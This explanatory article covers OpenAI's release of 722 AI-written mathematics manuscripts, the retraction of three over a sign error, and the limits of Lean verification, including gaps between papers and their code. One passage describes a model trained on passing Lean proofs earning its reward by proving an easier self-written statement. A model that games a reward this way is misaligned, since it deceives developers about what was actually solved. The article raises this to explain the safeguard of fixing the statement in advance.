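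OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says an internal audit by OpenAI found the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

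A Lean check catches sign errors. A reader can easily miss a wrong minus sign on page 60, but in Lean the next step would no longer follow. Lean also checks every step equally strictly, however long the proof or familiar the argument. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the more than half that lack a Lean proof, where he expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

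Even when a proof passes, the Lean code may not prove what the paper claims. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and published Lean code with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compares the code with OpenAI's paper and identifies places where the paper makes a stronger statement than the code proves. One is an estimate in a lemma, an intermediate result that the main proof depends on. An argument in the paper can therefore be wrong even if the code is flawless.

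This is unlikely to overturn the result. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution to the problem from the one in the paper, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who builds on the paper's argument would be relying on steps that no computer has checked.

A person therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions to confirm that they express the intended question. This is usually far less work than checking the whole proof. If a developer trains a model by rewarding any Lean proof that passes, and lets the model write the formal statement, the model can earn the reward by proving something easier than the original question. The developer can prevent this by setting the statement in advance.

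A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important. Scientific American reports that mathematicians found one result by OpenAI's model Astra less novel than it first seemed, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

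Lean can confirm that each published proof is valid, but not how often the model succeeds on a new problem. The collection contains only successes, drawn from about 4,000 attempts, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to list the problems its model failed to solve as well.

A valid proof can also be unreadable. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Readers can judge this kind of quality directly, and these complaints would still apply even if every result had a Lean proof.

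Some proofs still depend entirely on experts to check them. On October 26, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and the company has not published it. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.
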